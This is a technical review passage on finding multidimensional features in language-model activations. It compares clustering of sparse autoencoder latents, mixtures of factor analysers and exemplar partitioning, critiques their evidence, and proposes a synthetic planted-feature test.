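Weekdays are easy to recognise because researchers already know their order. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a structure whose meaning was not known in advance. A model could keep a probability for each of three hidden states that might have produced a text. The three probabilities sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. A simplex generalises this triangle to any number of states.

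Levinson took 16,384 latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and grouped their directions with K-subspaces, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. Levinson clustered directions instead of activations to find latents that write into similar subspaces of the model's activations and so might encode one variable together. Unlike cosine similarity, K-subspaces can group perpendicular directions if they lie in the same plane. But small clusters are weak evidence of shared structure, because a few directions always fit some subspace.

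Levinson then fit simplexes to the part of the activations that each cluster reconstructs. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed the geometric screening. When Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, only three groups passed. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the clustering finds real structure.

Latents that each respond to a different context can produce a triangle even if the model does not represent probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether an activation's position in the simplex predicted the probabilities of the next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 clusters passed: two both near the corners and in the interior, one only near the corners, and two only in the interior. None of the three random groups passed.

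That contrast is weaker than it looks. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, there would still be about a 29% chance that all three random groups failed. The random groups also had 17, 47 and 51 latents, so their "best single latent" was chosen from more candidates than in most of the real clusters. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, so it can outperform a single latent without representing probabilities.

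Levinson also tried to change the model's output by moving activations towards particular corners. In this test, the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most of the eight real clusters tested. One cluster of six latents scored 0.42 and also passed the prediction test near the corners. Two of its corners seem to correspond to the first and third person. The remaining corner was labelled as second-person address, but that label matched very few of the texts near it. This cluster is worth studying further, though Levinson calls the results preliminary.

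### Split, missed and merged features

Grouping latents is attractive mainly because the autoencoder has already separated the summed parts of each activation. Bhalla and colleagues also found that autoencoders of different designs learned different individual latents, but the latents that covered a given curved feature gave similar coordinates along it. Groups may therefore be more stable across designs than individual latents are.

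But the autoencoder may split a feature into many pieces. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to representing the months accounted for only 28% of the total activity. They also showed that a $d$-dimensional feature can force such splitting if an autoencoder may use only $k<d$ latents for it at a time. The number of latents needed to rebuild points of length $t$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ then grows at least in proportion to

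$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

If a feature is four-dimensional and only one latent is active at a time, halving the error multiplies this bound by eight. If $k$ is at least $d$, a basis is enough, although an $\ell_1$ penalty still favours extra latents.

Clustering may fail to regroup the latents that a feature has been split into, because their directions may not be similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit of a year, which were active once every ten years. Such latents do not form a simple chain of neighbours along the curve. The researchers also took the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and found that cosine similarity did not separate the concepts. The test was small, and it was unfavourable to chains because it left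 out the latents between the chosen three, which would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another if spread evenly round a circle. Engels and colleagues' weekday clusters show that cosine similarity can work when the intermediate latents are included.

Bhalla and colleagues had more success with the pattern of which latents are active together. They set $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

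$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once the rest are known. It is positive for latents that fire together and negative for latents for different weekdays, which rarely do. Grouping latents by the absolute value of $J_{ij}$ recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unfamiliar group related to measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

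Clustering latents by activity can also group ones that represent different things but occur in the same situations. The Ising model removes indirect links between latents, but two concepts that regularly appear together can still depend on each other directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), for example, linked latents with correlated activity in a self-driving network and found four groups of 27 to 64 latents. One group was most active when the car was stopped or moving slowly straight ahead, and another when it was driving straight at high speed. These groups are useful for sorting scenes, but the correlations don't show that each group is a single multidimensional feature.

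It is harder to measure how many features the method misses. Dalili and Mahdavi found a curve for people's ages in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and moving along it made the model favour "senior" over "child". Engels and colleagues had searched the same layer but reported only weekdays and months. The age latents may have been in a cluster the team did not inspect, or the clustering may have scattered them. Engels and colleagues suggest that other features may have more than two dimensions, be hard to interpret, or be few in number. Better clustering would help only with features that the autoencoder reconstructs.

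## Clustering language-model activations directly

Researchers have clustered activations directly, despite the objection that each activation sums many features. In the most extensive attempt, *From Directions to Regions*, the groups form something close to a union of affine subspaces. Simpler methods group activations by distance alone. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to run sparse self-expression on activations.

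### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues fit mixtures of factor analysers to activations from two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained twelve mixtures, using two layers of each model and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per mixture. Each was trained on 100 million activations computed on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. With 8,000 regions, there are on average 12,500 activations per region, far more than the 11 points needed to determine a ten-dimensional flat.

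Each region has a centre and ten loadings, the vectors that span its directions of variation. Rotating the loadings within their span leaves the model unchanged, so the individual loadings have no special status.

The result depends on the starting guess, as it does for K-subspaces. Shafran and colleagues took the initial centres from k-means on 4 million activations. Training from random centres took more steps than training from the k-means centres (38,880 against 28,008) and often led to poor solutions. Training from centres placed on random data points took the fewest steps, 26,136, but got stuck in local minima more often.

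Initialising with k-means favours regions that are far apart. Two planes that cross at a common centre would begin as several separate patches, which training would have to reassemble into the two planes. Ordinary clustering fails on such crossings, so this procedure may miss them too.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues had a language model read 25 typical contexts from each of several hundred regions and label the region broad or narrow. Broad regions cover a theme, such as film genres, while narrow ones cover a single word or pattern, such as "National". Narrow regions were more common in larger mixtures. In Gemma most regions became narrow, but in Llama most stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

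The loadings describe variation within a region, such as different uses of the same word. In the "National" region, moving along one loading promoted words such as "League" and "Football", while moving along another promoted "Commission" and "Congress".

Many concepts extend over several regions. In the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% of the 670 regions examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared a theme with all three. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The paper doesn't report how often randomly chosen regions share a theme, so it is unclear how much of this sharing is due to closeness.

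A mixture of flat patches should cover a curved feature in this way, but someone then has to work out which patches belong together. This is the same problem as regrouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

### How far activations lie from their flats

If activations lay near a union of ten-dimensional flats, projecting each one onto its flat would leave little error. Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error per coordinate on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The table compares sparse autoencoders with the largest mixtures and with 32,000 k-means centres.

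| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Nearest k-means centre | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

The paper's text describes the autoencoders as better in every setting, but in these numbers the mixture does better in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even k-means beats the autoencoder, so that autoencoder may have been a poor fit for the data.

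Across all sizes, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error, so the ten loadings removed roughly a quarter to a third of the squared error. Ten random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would remove less than half a per cent on average. The regions therefore have low-dimensional structure, but at least two thirds of the squared distance from the centre lies outside the fitted subspaces.

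This fit is much looser than the one for videos of rigid motion, where four dimensions captured almost all the variation. One would expect this if a region determines an activation's strongest features while many weaker ones vary independently.

### Locating variables the model uses

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixtures isolate variables that affect a model's output. They replaced part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input and checked whether the answer changed as intended. Three of the four tasks concern a named entity's continent, country or language, and the fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

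Desiderata-based masking used labelled examples to choose which components of the mixtures and the autoencoders to replace. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It also includes results for the same masking applied to the model's own coordinates, and for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from labels.

| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking alone | DAS |
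|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
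| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on every task, but it had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the autoencoders were trained on general text. Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for this comparison, with 25 to 250 regions, instead of using their large ones. They also reported the best of several settings.

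Two further experiments tested which parts of the mixture mattered. On the entity attributes in Gemma, the centres alone scored 86, 64 and 59, almost the same as the full mixture. A single factor analyser, with one centre and one set of loadings for all the data, also matched the full mixture. For these attributes, either the choice of region or a few global directions is enough, so the tasks provide no evidence for local subspaces.

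On multiple choice, by contrast, accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when only the centres were available, and a single factor analyser reached 35%. The mixture therefore needed both the regions and the directions within them, which is the paper's best evidence that local subspaces hold useful information.

This still does not establish that the feature is multidimensional. The position of an answer could be a one-dimensional feature whose direction differs between regions, and one loading per region would then be enough. PCA also scored 78% on this task in Gemma and beat the mixture in Llama, so the variable can be found without local directions.

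### Steering and interpretability scores

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation partway towards a region's centre and had a language model grade the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's concept. They tested 250 random centres and 250 random autoencoder latents in each setting, and kept the best of 15 steering strengths. Compared with latents, centres roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both centres and latents.

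This experiment used only the centres, so it did not test the subspaces. Using more regions did not consistently improve results. In a smaller test, adding a centre to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it cut the score from 0.24 to 0.12. The centres therefore seem to work as locations to move towards, unlike autoencoder latents, which work better as directions to add.

*MAxBench* also found that a subspace's location matters. It sampled points from a subspace fitted to a concept, steered the model towards them, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency, instruction-following and variety. Centring the subspace on the concept's mean instead of the origin improved the results for all four models. On the smallest model, random directions around the mean scored 1.39, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for directions fitted to the data. The fitted directions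 mattered more on the other models, where random directions did substantially worse.

*From Directions to Regions* compares mixtures with sparse autoencoders by their interpretable fraction, which is the summed lengths of the parts of an activation that judges found interpretable, divided by the summed lengths of all the parts. The fraction averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the sparse autoencoders, on 50 activations for each method.

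The two figures come from different tests:

- For a mixture, there are only two parts to judge. Graduate students assessed the part within the region by checking whether the activation shared a concept with its ten nearest neighbours there that was weak or absent in the ten farthest points.
- For an autoencoder, a language model checked whether an existing description of each active latent fitted the context. A latent could fail because its description was poor.

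The length weighting may also favour the mixture. If the centre is 8 units long and the other part 2, a sensible description of the centre alone gives a fraction of 0.8. If the activations are not centred first, the region's centre also includes any offset shared by all activations, which adds to its length but is not specific to the region. The scores are good evidence that the regions make sense to people, but they do not show that mixtures are three times as interpretable as autoencoders.

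### Looking for the weekdays

Shafran and colleagues did not test their mixtures on a known circle. MAxBench includes days of the week among its six concepts, but it used only the region most associated with them. That region scored 1.34, 1.51, 0.32 and 1.55 on the four models, while flat subspaces fitted to labelled examples of days scored between 1.70 and 1.84. If the days are spread over several regions, any single region will produce too little variety, so the test may understate what the mixture learned.

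The score also cannot distinguish a circle from a filled plane. A closed curve through the seven days of the week scored 1.93 on one model, higher than any flat subspace, but 1.71 on Llama, slightly lower than every flat subspace.

If the weekdays form seven separate groups, as Gupta and colleagues found, clustering should give seven regions rather than one, with their centres near a plane and in calendar order around a circle. One could look for this circle by running PCA on the centres of neighbouring regions, much as Engels and colleagues did with activations rebuilt from clusters of latents. The ten loadings inside the "Tuesday" region would not reveal it.

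Other features could still interfere with the clustering. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that combined a clock time with a weekday, the first principal component mostly reflected the time, and the weekdays were arranged in the plane of the second and third. A method that groups by distance could separate morning from evening before it separated Monday from Tuesday.

Block-sparse models avoid this difficulty. Dalili and Mahdavi trained one on Mistral 7B, and the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single block.

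### Grouping by distance alone

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does without subspaces altogether. The method makes one pass through the data:

1. Subtract a fixed estimate of the shared offset from each activation and scale the result to length 1.
2. If the nearest stored activation, or exemplar, is within a chosen angular distance, assign the new activation to its region.
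3. Otherwise, store the new activation as another exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, adds no exemplars.

The distance threshold determines the number of regions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a tight threshold gave 20,295 regions and a loose one gave 203. Clustering with the tight threshold needed 15 million activations, compared with 4 billion for a standard sparse autoencoder.

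Rumbelow tested the method on 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting which texts contain a given concept, and used labelled examples to select the best region for each one. The average AUC on new texts was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for autoencoder latents selected in the same way and 0.946 for directions fitted to the labels. But a supervised classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect many of these concepts.

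The detector measured the angle between each token's activation and the region's mean, whether or not the token belonged to the region. It therefore tested the means as directions and barely tested the partition. Rumbelow tested the partition separately by giving a classifier only the share of a text's tokens in each region. With 20,295 regions, the classifier was 90.5% as accurate as one that used the full activations, and with 203 regions it was 82% as accurate.

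The regions depend on the order of the data, because the first activation in an area becomes its exemplar. When Rumbelow rebuilt the regions with the data in a different order, the means of matched regions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the most stable fifth and 0.6 in the least stable. A region's size and how closely its members agree predict its stability fairly well.

Plain k-means also finds groups that people recognise. In one test on a million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it produced clusters for place names, verbs and biomedical terms, among others. A language model could distinguish twenty examples of one cluster from a mixed set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for autoencoder latents. The comparison was uneven, because with 64 clusters the examples were the 0.01% of a typical cluster's members closest to its centre, while for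 a typical latent they were about half of the available examples.

A small experiment by Rumbelow shows that coherent groups are not the same as separate features. The prompts contained a number and two colours, such as "40 (blue) red", and the activations came from the final word. A loose threshold produced three regions, one for each final colour, and a tighter one produced six, one for each ordered pair of colours. No threshold produced a region that collected all the prompts with blue in brackets.

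Distances to several regions recovered some of the missing information. With three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets. But Rumbelow points out that closeness to two regions does not split an activation into a sum of two parts. When one feature is always weaker than another, it can only subdivide the stronger feature's regions, so finer clustering multiplies the combinations.

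### Could sparse self-expression run on activations?

The closest existing work uses either a different graph or different data. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) linked prompts with similar autoencoder latents and searched the graph for communities. This recovered groups of languages more reliably than standard clustering methods, but the links were based on distance rather than reconstruction. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses self-expression, but applies it to the gradients of observed variables in a causal model.

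Computing power is not the obstacle. For 100 million activations of 4,096 numbers, one pass through all the inner products takes

$$(10^8)^2\times4{,}096\approx4\times10^{19}$$

multiplications and additions. A processor that does $10^{14}$ per second, as a single modern AI chip can, would need about five days. A ten-dimensional affine region spans 11 linear dimensions, so orthogonal matching pursuit would need about 11 passes, or half a day on a hundred such chips. The coefficients would fill only about 18 gigabytes. Spectral clustering into 8,000 groups is more awkward, since its eigenvectors would fill 3.2 terabytes.

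A far smaller first experiment could use a million activations. Each pass would take about 40 seconds, the eigenvectors would fill 32 gigabytes, and 8,000 regions would still average 125 activations each.

The geometry is a more serious concern. The guarantees for low-rank representation and least squares assume independent subspaces, and at most 409 subspaces of dimension 10 can be independent in 4,096 dimensions, so the guarantees don't cover 8,000. Sparse self-expression does not need independence. If the 8,000 subspaces are randomly oriented and each has 12,500 points lying exactly on it, Soltanolkotabi and Candès's theorem allows dimensions up to about 16, assuming its constant takes the high-density value, so 10 would be within the limit.

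Real activations violate the theorem's other assumptions. For example, they share an offset. If this offset were three times as long as the rest of each activation, two activations with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the overall mean removes most of the offset, but each region still has its own centre, so the affine version of the method is needed. Appending the same small number to every centred activation gives this version. The number has to be small because it is also an offset that all the points share.

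Noise is probably the greater difficulty. In Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, the part of an activation outside its flat was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the part along the loadings. This is far above the ratio of 0.3 at which the LASSO made no false discoveries in simulation. Self-expression might still group activations correctly when the centres of their regions are far apart, but clustering by distance alone can do that too. Self-expression would improve on distance only if it also recovered the directions within regions or separated regions that cross.

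A smaller problem is that documents with the same opening words give identical activations for those words. Removing these duplicates before clustering keeps them from splitting off as tiny clusters.

### A test with planted features

Tests on real activations cannot settle whether clustering finds multidimensional features, because nobody knows all the features those activations contain. Adding known features to the activations would solve this problem. Fel and colleagues used artificial data with known features, but they did not test self-expression, and every point in their data had four features.

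A more decisive version would use real activations as the background and vary the number of planted features. Dalili and Mahdavi's model of an activation provides a suitable form:

$$h=b+\sum_{i\in A}V_iz_i ,$$

where $b$ is a real activation instead of their random noise, $V_i$ is a basis for the plane of planted feature $i$, and $A$ is the set of $s$ planted features present. They also give a limit on how similar the planes can be. If no direction in one plane has a cosine above $\mu$ with a direction in another, their condition for recovering the active parts is

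$$s<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

With $\mu=0.05$, up to ten features can be present at once. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Plant 100 features in a million activations. Make some of them continuous circles and some rings of seven separate points. As a control, let others consist of two independent one-dimensional features that share a plane.
2. Vary $s$ from 1 to 10, and vary the length of the planted parts relative to the background.
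3. Run sparse self-expression, a mixture of factor analysers, clustering of autoencoder latents and a block-sparse model, all without labels.
4. For each planted plane, find the closest subspace of at most three dimensions that each method returns. Measure how well its coordinates predict the planted values in new activations.
5. Repeat the search on the original activations with nothing planted, to see how good a match arises by chance.

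The limit of three dimensions is needed because a large enough subspace would contain the plane regardless of what the method had learned. For regions, the candidates should include subspaces fitted to the centres of neighbouring regions, since a ring of seven points may appear only among those centres.

With two planted features per activation, there are 4,950 possible pairs and about 200 activations for each, but with five there are about 75 million possible combinations. Clustering should therefore succeed when $s$ is 1 and the planted part is much longer than the background, and if it fails even then, the problem is in the algorithm. If self-expression still recovers individual planes when $s$ is 5 and no feature dominates, the objection based on sums of features is wrong, at least for data of this kind.

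Success would justify searching the original activations for unknown features. Any plane found this way would need the same causal check that Engels and colleagues used for weekdays.
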